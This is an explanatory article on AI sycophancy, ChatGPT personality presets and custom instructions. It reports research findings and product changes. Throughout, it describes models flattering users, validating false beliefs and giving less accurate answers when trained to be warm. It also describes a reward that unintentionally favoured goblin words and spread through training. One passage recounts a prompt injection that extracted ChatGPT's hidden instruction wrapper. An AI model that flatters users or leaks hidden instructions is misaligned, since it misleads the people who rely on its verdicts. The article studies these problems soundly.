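# Custom instructions, personality presets and why users rarely ask AI for candour

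## Sycophancy, candour and bluntness

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI language model to agree with, praise or validate its user more than is warranted. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude show it to varying degrees. Users can ask for franker answers through settings, standing instructions or individual messages, but the available evidence suggests that few do.

Candour means giving a verdict based on merit, whether or not the user will like it. Suppose a job applicant asks a chatbot for its opinion of a cover letter that misspells the employer's name and repeats the CV line by line. Calling the letter compelling would be sycophantic, while pointing out the misspelling and the repetition would be candid. If the letter were excellent, calling it compelling would be candid too.

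Researchers define sycophancy differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the popular definition as a tendency to match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) widened this to "social sycophancy", where the model affirms the user's actions or self-image and there may be no fact to check. They tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, treat praise separately, since a model can disagree with someone and still praise them too much. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) finds one worry common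 to these usages, that training puts the user's approval ahead of accuracy.

Sycophancy is more common in subjects without clear right answers. Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on moral reasoning and in 0.3% of its answers on chemistry. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

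### How preference training favours agreement

Sycophancy comes partly from preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate higher. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to build a reward model, a program that scores answers by predicting how much raters would like them. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this training increases sycophancy. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. When β is small, agreement with false beliefs grows if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones, though a model that almost always corrected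 a given error before training changes little.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a compatible account of an update that the company withdrew in April 2025, blaming too much weight on short-term feedback. But raters favour agreement less than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public sets of human comparisons. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement. On false claims about moral or personal matters, raters leaned towards validation by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, but slightly against it in Community Alignment, which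 samples annotators from five countries.

Developers also use AI models to rate answers, and the rating instructions can contain the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness. Its criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views and marked down answers that challenged them. A small model trained on criteria for 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% after training on criteria for the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, so the result establishes a mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect is in commercial products.

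### The layers that shape an answer

Training comes first in a stack of influences. The table lists them in order.

| Layer | What it is | Does the user control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What the model learned before release, including from preference training | No |
| Provider's system prompt | Text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave; users normally do not see it | No |
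| Personality preset | A ready-made style from a menu | Yes, but only the choice and not the wording |
| Custom instructions | Standing text that the user writes once in the settings and the product supplies in each chat | Yes |
| Memory | Notes and past chats that the product stores and supplies later | Partly; users can usually delete it or switch it off |
| The message | What the user types now | Yes |

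The default is the behaviour a user gets without changing any settings. A user who keeps the default controls only their message, though the product may add memory to it.

Settings that the user controls do not always take precedence. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Under Anthropic's comparable document, its constitution for Claude, if the wishes of the user and a business that has built a product on Claude genuinely conflict, Claude should generally follow the business unless that means working against the user's basic interests. A system prompt that the user has never seen could therefore override their request for a frank manner.

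A model's memory of a user can make it more likely to agree with them, even when nobody has asked for that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a question containing a doubtful claim, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person asking. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, whereas a profile of someone else made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the question. The people were synthetic and the questions were written for the study, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often real users meet the problem.

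### Verdict and tone

Bluntness is a direct, unsoftened way of delivering a verdict, while candour concerns what the verdict is. A model can show either without the other. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, draw this distinction with the example of a user who likes a bad poem. The model can acknowledge why the user likes it and still call it flawed, or it can say flatly that it likes the poem too.

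A hypothetical business plan illustrates all four combinations. A user wants to lease a dog-grooming van that costs £190 a day to run, and expects to wash five dogs a day at £35 each. That would bring in £175, so the van would lose £15 a day.

| | Flattering | Candid |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "What a lovely idea. You obviously care about dogs, and the figures look healthy. I'd go ahead." | "You obviously care about dogs, and people do want this service. As planned, though, the van loses £15 a day. I'd hold off on the lease until you can fit in a sixth dog or charge more." |
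| Blunt | "Stop second-guessing yourself. Good plan, solid figures. Sign the lease." | "It loses £15 a day. Don't sign." |

Both candid answers would keep the user from signing the lease. The blunt and flattering answer may be the most misleading of the four, because a curt tone is easy to mistake for honesty.

A harsh response goes beyond bluntness by being hostile or by rating the work lower than it deserves. A contrarian model opposes a view because the user holds it, so the user's opinion determines its verdict, just as it does with a sycophantic model. Contradicting the user is also not a reliable sign of candour. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong. A model that answers "No, you did not do anything wrong" has contradicted the user and may well have flattered them.

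Researchers' measures of sycophancy also fail to separate tone from verdict. Isley and colleagues took human comments telling Reddit posters that they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to sound more receptive, for instance by acknowledging the poster's point of view. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as markedly more sycophantic on four common indicators. A model may therefore get a better score on such indicators by being cold. Participants in a separate 200-person experiment rated receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, but receptive versions of AI-written comments only 0.13 points higher. The overall preference for receptive versions held even among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong.

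In practice, tone and verdict do affect each other. Isley and colleagues found that simply prompting a model to be more receptive can also make it more deferential. When they first anchored the model to its independent judgement, it became much more receptive without becoming more deferential.

### Measuring candour

One way to keep tone out of the measurement is to give a model work of known quality and count how often it praises each kind. The measure is discrimination, D:

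D = P(praise given good work) − P(praise given bad work)

D is 1 if the model praises all the good work and none of the bad. It is 0 if the model is equally likely to praise good and bad work, in which case the user learns nothing from the praise. Statisticians call the same quantity Youden's index and use it to judge medical tests.

The following numbers are invented. A model reads 100 good business plans and 100 bad ones under three settings.

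| Setting | Good plans praised | Bad plans praised | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95 | 80 | 0.15 |
| Harsh | 40 | 25 | 0.15 |
| Candid | 85 | 20 | 0.65 |

A user who switches from the default to the harsh setting will notice much less praise and more criticism of bad plans. But the rate of praise falls by 55 points for good and bad plans alike, and the model is no better at telling them apart. If praise counts as a verdict of "good" and its absence as a verdict of "bad", the model judges 115 of the 200 plans correctly under either setting. Under the harsh setting, more of the mistakes affect people with good plans. The default praises 80 bad plans and fails to praise 5 good ones, while the harsh setting praises 25 bad plans and fails to praise 60 good ones. The candid setting judges 165 plans correctly.

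Many of those 60 missing compliments are overcorrection, meaning that the model criticises or disagrees because somebody asked it to, even when the work is sound. A measure of flattery alone will miss this. Vennemeyer and colleagues score the praise in an answer, subtract the praise that the situation warrants, and count any shortfall as zero. That suits their purpose of detecting excess praise, but a model that never praised anything would get a perfect score (D = 0).

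D has its own weakness, because it is only as reliable as someone's judgment of which work is good and which is bad. That judgment is easy for arithmetic but partly a matter of taste for a business plan or a poem. What counts as warranted praise also depends on who did the work. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept warm encouragement for a five-year-old's correct sum but call similar words to an engineer excessive. When they asked two experienced schoolteachers to mark which answers contained excessive praise, the teachers' agreement was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

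Real models can behave much like the harsh setting. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) attached a suggested answer to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source that the prompt called trustworthy. The model had first answered half of the questions wrong, and for those the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but much of its apparent independence was a general reluctance to change its answer. It followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Within a single model, system prompts against sycophancy similarly lowered deference to both the user and the trustworthy source.

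*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) treats reducing sycophancy as a matter of making models selective about when they change their answers. It measured how often a model yields to unsupported pressure and how often it revises its answer on real evidence, and found that remedies often improved one but worsened the other.

### Comfort, and users who are right

A useful definition of sycophancy leaves room for kind words and agreement. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. The document forbids even white lies, so Claude should not say that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight gives clarity the owner did not have at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

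*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) classes an answer as sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user signals a belief or wish, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift makes the answer less grounded in truth, for example by leaving out a needed correction. The comfort the constitution describes is not sycophantic by this rule. It may meet the first two conditions, but it leaves the owner believing nothing false. Telling the owner "Nothing could have been done" meets all three. Comfort here is a form of validation, an answer that affirms the user's feelings, beliefs or actions, and validation is sycophantic only when it is unwarranted.

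The line can still be hard to draw, because the constitution lets Claude choose what to emphasise but also lists selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression. If the owner asks directly whether an earlier visit to the vet would have saved the animal, and it probably would have, Claude can frame that answer kindly but must still give it. D does not help in such a conversation, since the owner has not submitted any work for a verdict.

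Models should also be tested on users who are right. If someone spots a mistake in an invoice and asks the chatbot to check, it should confirm the mistake, and a model that looks for an objection just to seem independent has overcorrected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first label whether each claim is valid, so their grading never penalises a model for agreeing with a valid one. They class a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback, but their headline rate leaves this out, so it needs to be reported alongside a measure of such pushback.

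*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measures how often models accept a user's hesitant suggestion of the correct answer, using 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. On Llama 2, an older model, prompting for step-by-step reasoning gave the highest acceptance, 75.2%, but did poorly at resisting users who were wrong. The paper's proposed training method reached 72.1% and resisted wrong suggestions much better. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that cruder remedies can also make models reject valid corrections. In that analysis, an internal "sycophancy direction", a pattern of activity that researchers use to steer a model, also suppressed agreement with users who were correct.

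A user can also be right without giving the model any reason to think so. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by which answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, a model that keeps a well-supported answer when a user merely asserts otherwise has not failed, even if the user later proves right.

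## How personality presets work and what they change

In 2025, after withdrawing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let ChatGPT users who disliked the chatbot's usual behaviour choose from "multiple default personalities". It released the first of these presets a few months later and has revised the menu several times since.

### ChatGPT's menu, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI launched four presets with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company described them as a way to change ChatGPT's manner without writing a prompt. They were optional and at first worked only in text chats.

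On 12 November, OpenAI renamed the original four presets and added Professional, Candid and Quirky (*GPT‑5.1*, 2025). It said the new options reflected how people already steered the model. The same release made the default personality warmer, so it also changed for people who had never opened the settings.

OpenAI then added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists on 19 December, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI now lets users customize how enthusiastic ChatGPT is*. Users can set each control to more, default or less. OpenAI had begun testing similar controls with a small number of users in November. ChatGPT can also offer to change these settings when a user asks for a certain tone during a chat.

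OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026. By September 2026 the menu consisted of Default and six presets. The table lists them with the descriptions from OpenAI's help page, and also includes Nerdy.

| Preset | Origin | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The standard style | Clear and neutral |
| Professional | New in November 2025 | Polished and precise |
| Friendly | Listener, August 2025 | Warm and chatty |
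| Candid | New in November 2025 | Direct and encouraging, with honest feedback |
| Quirky | New in November 2025 | Playful and imaginative |
| Efficient | Robot, August 2025 | Concise and plain |
| Cynical | Cynic, August 2025 | Sarcastic and dry |
| Nerdy (retired March 2026) | Nerd, August 2025 | Exploratory and enthusiastic |

A preset applies to every chat, including those already under way, but not to everything ChatGPT writes. If a user with Friendly selected asks for code, they get ordinary code without the chattiness. ChatGPT likewise follows the user's instructions and the context when it writes emails and CVs. A job applicant who selects Candid should therefore expect different feedback on a cover letter, but not necessarily a different letter if ChatGPT drafts it.

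Other settings can weaken a preset. For example, OpenAI says a saved memory that the user prefers serious, professional answers may override the visible traits of a more playful personality. Instructions during a conversation can do the same.

Rival products offered less choice when Tom's Guide compared them in December 2025. Claude had a set of ready-made styles and let users create their own, while Gemini and Grok allowed little adjustment. These options may have changed since.

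### How a preset reaches the model

Choosing a preset adds text to the system prompt. OpenAI's developer guide *Shaping your agent's personality* compares ChatGPT's presets to the personality instructions developers can write for their own AI agents. OpenAI has also trained its models to follow such instructions, and training for one preset can affect people who never choose it.

The Nerdy preset is the documented case. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase seemed harmless until OpenAI's staff and users noticed a bigger one with GPT-5.4.

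The Nerdy preset produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt told the model to be a "nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", to promote truth and critical thinking, and to undercut pretension with playful language. The part of the prompt that OpenAI published does not mention goblins.

OpenAI was also using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answer that earn high rewards. One of the rewards was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same task without those words. OpenAI had wanted to encourage playfulness and didn't know it was also rewarding these words.

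OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt. The absolute rate stayed much lower in those answers. To take invented numbers, if mentions went from 10 to 20 per thousand answers with the prompt, they might go from 1 to 2 per thousand without it.

A feedback loop then reinforced the habit. Developers often reuse a model's own answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, and OpenAI found many such answers in the data for its next model, GPT-5.5. That model mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy preset.

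OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. So for Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning goblins. The explanation rests on OpenAI's internal data, and the company does not report training a comparison model without the Nerdy reward. Still, the timing, the concentration of creature words under one preset and the bias in the reward all support the explanation.

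The Nerdy case shows that training one preset can affect the model's behaviour outside it. Goblins are a trivial problem, but the same mechanism could matter for candour. A reward for sounding candid might encourage phrases such as "honestly" or "here's the blunt truth" without improving the model's judgement. A reward for warmth under Friendly might make the default warmer too. OpenAI has not described either of these happening, and a verbal tic may spread more easily than a tendency to agree.

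### Whether Candid changes the verdict

OpenAI says on its help page that a personality "only guides how ChatGPT communicates" and does not change what ChatGPT can do. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* in November 2025 that the capabilities stay the same and the style differs. Yet OpenAI also promises that the Candid preset will give honest feedback, with clear warnings about risks and gaps. It recommends Candid for checking plans and drafts "where sugarcoating would get in the way".

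These statements are hard to reconcile, because a warning is part of the content of an answer. If Candid mentions that the dog-grooming van loses £15 a day and Default doesn't, the preset has changed the advice. If both mention it, Default was already honest, and Candid only removes some padding. In a middle case, both mention the loss, but Candid does so in the first line and Default in the sixth. The verdict is then the same, but a hurried reader might sign the lease after reading Default's answer and not after reading Candid's.

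OpenAI has published sample answers that allow a rough comparison. In one example, a user says that somebody read their message an hour ago and asks whether they are overthinking it.

| Preset | Verdict in the sample answer | Comfort in the sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Implied: people fill a silence with theories, and the theories are usually unhelpful | The reaction is "totally normal" |
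| Efficient | The user is assuming intent from silence, and an hour's wait supports no conclusion | None |
| Candid | "Probably, yeah" | The worry is human, and the silence means nothing about the user |
| Cynical | Implied: the user's brain is inventing plot twists | The silence is no judgement on the user's worth |

All four answers conclude that the user is reading too much into an hour's silence. Candid gets there faster than Default but offers at least as much comfort. Its opening is close to that of the Friendly sample, which begins "Probably" and adds that overthinking is no moral failing. Efficient stays closest to the evidence. Candid first tells the user that the silence means nothing about them, then advises treating silence as unknown, which is a weaker and more defensible claim. Of the seven samples for this question, only the Professional one offers to look at the message, which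 might help settle the matter.

The presets differ a little more when a user asks whether they could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket. Default begins with "Technically… maybe", Efficient with "Possible but limited" and Candid with "not really". Read alone, these openings give different answers, but the longer samples mostly agree that a raccoon might hold a racket and would never play properly. Every preset answers yes when asked whether ants farm fungi.

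OpenAI chose these samples to illustrate tone, so they are poor evidence about candour. None of them shows a user submitting weak work and hoping for praise. The worried texter was probably overthinking, so a sycophantic model and a candid one could both have reassured them.

Hands-on reviews fit the view that presets mainly alter tone. *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities*, a post on the blog Daring Fireball, compares OpenAI's published default answer to a request for relaxation tips with the answers its writer got from two presets, Efficient and Cynical. The default answer opened with "I've got you, Ron" and the Efficient one with "Quick, simple ways to reduce stress", but both recommended slow breathing, relaxing the shoulders and stepping outside. The Cynical answer expressed sympathy, and the writer found it neither cynical nor sarcastic.

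The same writer had used custom instructions to ask for a neutral tone. These backfired when combined with the Robot preset, because ChatGPT sometimes prefaced its answers with a notice that the facts would come without sentimentality. The writer deleted the instructions and kept the preset. This is only one person's experience, but it illustrates a model labelling its answers as blunt instead of keeping them brief.

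*Introducing GPT‑5* gives sycophancy figures only for the model as a whole. On prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the rate of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI said that all four original presets met or exceeded its internal bar for reducing sycophancy, but it gave no scores for them. A preset could meet that bar without being more candid than the default. OpenAI's claim about the presets also predates the Candid preset, and the company did not repeat it in the GPT-5.1 announcement.

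A direct test would be to submit the same good and bad work under each preset and compare discrimination (D). If Candid behaved like the harsh setting in the earlier example, D would not change, but users would probably still feel they were getting more honest feedback.

### What warmth does to accuracy

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1 includes an example of how a change in tone may alter a verdict. A user who spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 answers that most people "probably didn't think that". GPT-5.1, which OpenAI presents as warmer and more empathetic, answers "no, they didn't" and adds that anyone who noticed probably respected the user for carrying on. Neither model had evidence of what the colleagues thought, but the warmer answer drops the doubt. The models also differ in other ways, so the example doesn't establish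 that warmth caused the change.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the connection experimentally in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style. They then trained five models (GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, a Mistral model and a Qwen model) to imitate the rewritten answers.

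In the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve all factual details in its rewrites while expressing empathy, validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. They compared 50 random rewrites with the originals to check that the content had survived. The training was therefore meant to change only the style.

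The models nevertheless became less accurate. The researchers gave each model, before and after training, questions with verifiable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. Errors rose on all four sets, by between 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points, or about seven extra wrong answers in every hundred. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above that average.)

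The researchers then added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. The table gives the difference in error rate between the warm models and the originals.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors in warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
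| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.87 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models and are not exactly comparable, but they show clearly enough that warm models did worst when users were sad or mistaken. A kind friend might hesitate to correct someone in those situations, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that models learn this habit from human writing, where warmth often goes with avoiding contradiction.

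Several checks make other explanations less likely. The warm models performed about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

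In the check most useful for judging blunt presets, the researchers trained three of the models in the opposite direction, on rewrites in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. GPT-4o and Qwen changed little, and the larger Llama model improved slightly. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

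These results count against warm presets but only weakly support blunt ones. Removing warmth may avoid some errors, but in two of the three models a cold style improved little on the original. Every belief the researchers added was false, so the results cannot show whether cold models are fair to users who are right, or whether some of their apparent independence is overcorrection.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested something closer to a preset by putting the warmth instructions in three models' system prompts instead of training the models. Accuracy fell again in some conditions, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, came when users stated false beliefs. A ChatGPT preset may fall between the two methods, since the Nerdy preset combined a system prompt with a training reward.

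It is unclear how far these numbers apply to current products. The five models date from 2024, and companies train their chatbots with more elaborate methods than the researchers used. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be rare. But the researchers trained the models on ordinary conversations, while companies building AI companions may use much more intimate material. The researchers also found early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, where errors are harder to count.

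The study also combined warmth with validation, because the instructions asked for both. A developer might be able to train a model to be kind without making it more agreeable. Isley and colleagues made a model more receptive but no more deferential, which suggests that this is possible. Ibrahim and colleagues themselves suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

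### Asking for more warmth

The menu that offers Candid also lets users turn warmth up. In *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes the higher setting as more sincere and kind, and the lower one as emotionally neutral but equally long and complete. Its examples answer a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. The warmer version starts with "You've got this", although the user has said nothing about their chances, then suggests preparing a few strong stories, practising aloud and showing curiosity about the team. The neutral version leaves out the reassurance and suggests researching the company and confirming the logistics, which the warmer one does not mention.

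Those examples are only a sentence or two long, and OpenAI wrote them to show a difference in tone, but they illustrate how encouragement can take the place of advice. The lower setting may not remove encouragement. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer chose Professional, reduced warmth and enthusiasm, and told ChatGPT that Christmas was a few days away. ChatGPT replied that being organised already would be "a small victory worth enjoying" and that anyone who wasn't organised had plenty of company.

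Users can combine conflicting settings. The reviewer also tried Cynical with extra warmth and enthusiasm, and ChatGPT joked about panicking shoppers before advising them to be gentler with themselves. The reviewer liked the result and considered keeping it. Simo warned in her November post that personalisation would not help people if it only told them what they wanted to hear, but OpenAI's instructions for the warmth control do not mention any possible loss of accuracy. A user can select both Candid and "more" warmth, and OpenAI explains that the two settings work together, but not what happens when an honest verdict would be unwelcome.

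## Custom instructions and popular prompts against flattery

Custom instructions, unlike presets, let users choose the wording. OpenAI launched the feature in July 2023, two years before its first presets. Some users who dislike ChatGPT's flattery have tried to stop it with custom instructions.

### How the text reaches the model

On the day custom instructions launched, a developer known as swyx tricked ChatGPT into repeating the hidden wording around a user's text, as Willison reported in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. The wording introduced the text as a user profile "not relevant to 99% of requests" and instructed the model to consider, before answering, how closely the request related to the profile. OpenAI may have rewritten this since, and a model can misquote its own instructions, but the example shows how a product can weaken what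 a user writes by telling the model that it rarely applies.

The early version of custom instructions had separate fields for facts about the user and directions on how to respond. Boston College's guide, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, says the directions had a much greater effect, so a request for candour would probably have had less effect if placed among the facts. OpenAI's current help page, also titled *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, directs users to a single field, which holds 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. OpenAI tells developers to use a system message for a similar effect, which fits the evidence from 2023 that custom instructions become part of the system prompt. Unless users opt out, OpenAI also uses their instructions to improve its models, partly to teach them to follow instructions "without overdoing it".

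The help page says in one passage that edits apply immediately to all chats, including existing ones, and in another that they apply only to future conversations. When comparing two instructions, it is therefore safer to start a new chat for each.

A specific request in the current message can override a standing instruction. In Boston College's example, a user whose custom instructions ask for succinct answers in bullet points still gets a long explanation after requesting one in the chat. A user can also ask for candour once without changing the settings. But someone with a standing instruction to be candid may override it by adding "please be gentle with this one". Presets can interfere too, as the Daring Fireball writer found when his request for a neutral tone clashed with the Robot preset.

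### What Reddit users try

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *AI Sycophancy*, studied how people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, notice and respond to flattery. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 users from July to December 2025. Because many people complain about flattery without using the word "sycophancy", the researchers searched the forum for the 73 terms from the academic literature that were closest to it in meaning. They then read posts and comments closely, grouped what they found into themes, and estimated how common each theme was by counting words associated with it.

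Some users had tested ChatGPT before trying to change it. One gave it weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others asked another chatbot the same question, or reworded the question to see whether the answer would change to match. One posed as someone who had just raged at another person, insisted that the outburst had been calm and tactical, and received a compliment on being collected.

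Their remedies included custom instructions, roles saved in memory, and prompts they had asked ChatGPT to write. One user set up an "initiative mode" that a single word would switch on; otherwise, ChatGPT was to answer the question and stop. Another gave it detailed notes from counselling sessions and told it to imitate the therapist. When nothing worked, people skipped the first paragraph of each answer, moved to a rival such as Claude, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Some thought the customisation options made the model less intelligent.

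The researchers estimated that 7.97% of discussions concerned custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. If that means 7.97% of all posts and comments, it comes to about 11,500. The figure doesn't measure how many ChatGPT users, or even forum members, write such instructions. The researchers had searched for words related to sycophancy, so the discussions were already on or near the subject. People who post about ChatGPT's manner on a forum also probably care more about it than most users do. The average user in the data wrote 2.7 posts or comments, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of the total.

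Word counts also miss unusual phrasing and can't distinguish people who recommend a prompt from those who mock it. Noshin and colleagues call their figures estimates, not true prevalence. The same caution applies to their finding that 9.46% of discussions expressed serious concerns about sycophancy while 9.96% were positive about it or related behaviour, because a complaint that quotes ChatGPT's "Beautiful" or "Perfect" contains positive words. But the close reading did find forum users who valued the affirmation, including some who were dealing with trauma or isolation.

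### Popular requests, by what they ask for

The simplest instructions ban compliments, emojis and openings such as "Great question". These should be easy for a model to follow because the banned phrases are easy to recognise. One Reddit user claimed, from personal impression, that ChatGPT responds better to being told what to do than what not to do, and recommended listing acceptable openings instead of banning bad ones. Either approach can remove the compliment from an answer and leave a mistaken recommendation in place.

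Users also commonly ask the model to take a critical role, such as a rigorous instructor or a critical colleague. Human writing contains many examples of such people finding fault, so the role gives the model a pattern to follow and some idea of the standard to apply. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) offers indirect support. When models were given personal details about a user, they challenged the user's assumptions more in advice tasks but became more open to the user's position in debates. The researchers attribute this to the difference between an adviser and a peer. However, they inferred those roles from the tasks rather than assigning them in the prompt, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

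Requests for "brutal honesty" go further, and the widely shared "Absolute Mode" prompt is the extreme case. Straico's *Absolute Mode Directive*, a ready-made copy of the prompt, links to an r/ChatGPT post titled "The prompt that makes ChatGPT go cold". The prompt bans filler, hype, questions, offers, suggestions, motivational remarks and matching the user's mood. The model must write bluntly and stop as soon as it has delivered the information.

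Nearly all of Absolute Mode concerns the model's manner. It might work, because it removes many of the habits through which flattery shows, but it does not tell the model to check a claim, compare a draft with a standard or say when the work is good. Its order to suppress satisfaction scores cannot undo preference training. Some of the bans could even make feedback worse, since a model that followed them literally could not ask which job a cover letter was for or suggest a better opening. A model could obey every line and still approve the lease on the loss-making dog-grooming van. Another reason for doubt is that a colder style did little for accuracy in two of the three cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained.

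A request for weaknesses, such as "What am I overlooking?", changes the content of the answer more directly, because the model cannot satisfy it with approval alone. But the question assumes there are weaknesses to find, so a model asked for three flaws in a sound plan is likely to supply three. When a plan does have flaws, the model may miss the ones that matter. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,300 stories with planted writing problems. The feedback was specific and mostly accurate, but the models often missed the biggest problem and often misjudged whether to criticise or praise.

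Some users allow praise but insist that it be specific. "The second paragraph explains the gap in your CV" is easier to check than "compelling letter", and requiring a model to point to a passage may make it less likely to praise an empty one. For this reason, *Writor*, a writing tool described in *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), pairs its criticism with specific praise. An audit found this praise more specific than praise from a generic prompt for positive feedback, but specificity was still the lowest-rated quality of the tool's feedback overall. The audit also did not establish whether the praise was deserved, since a model can praise a specific sentence that should be cut.

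The last piece of advice concerns grammar. One Reddit user replaced "You are" with "Be" in the settings and reported that ChatGPT then sounded robotic, like Alexa. The user's theory was that the model reads "be" as a command and "you are" as a description of a character. This is one person's report, and it concerns tone. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) provide some indirect evidence that commands influence models. They added remarks favouring one answer to their questions, and remarks phrased as commands, such as "Consider that it's certainly A", influenced the models most consistently. They did not test commands about how to give feedback.

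### Measured effects

Bhalla and Gligorić also tested what happens when a prompt simply forbids sycophancy. They used 500 contested yes-or-no questions from debate websites and added a remark suggesting that the answer was yes or that it was no. Their score, S, compares the two cases:

S = log₁₀ [P(yes, when nudged towards yes) ÷ P(yes, when nudged towards no)]

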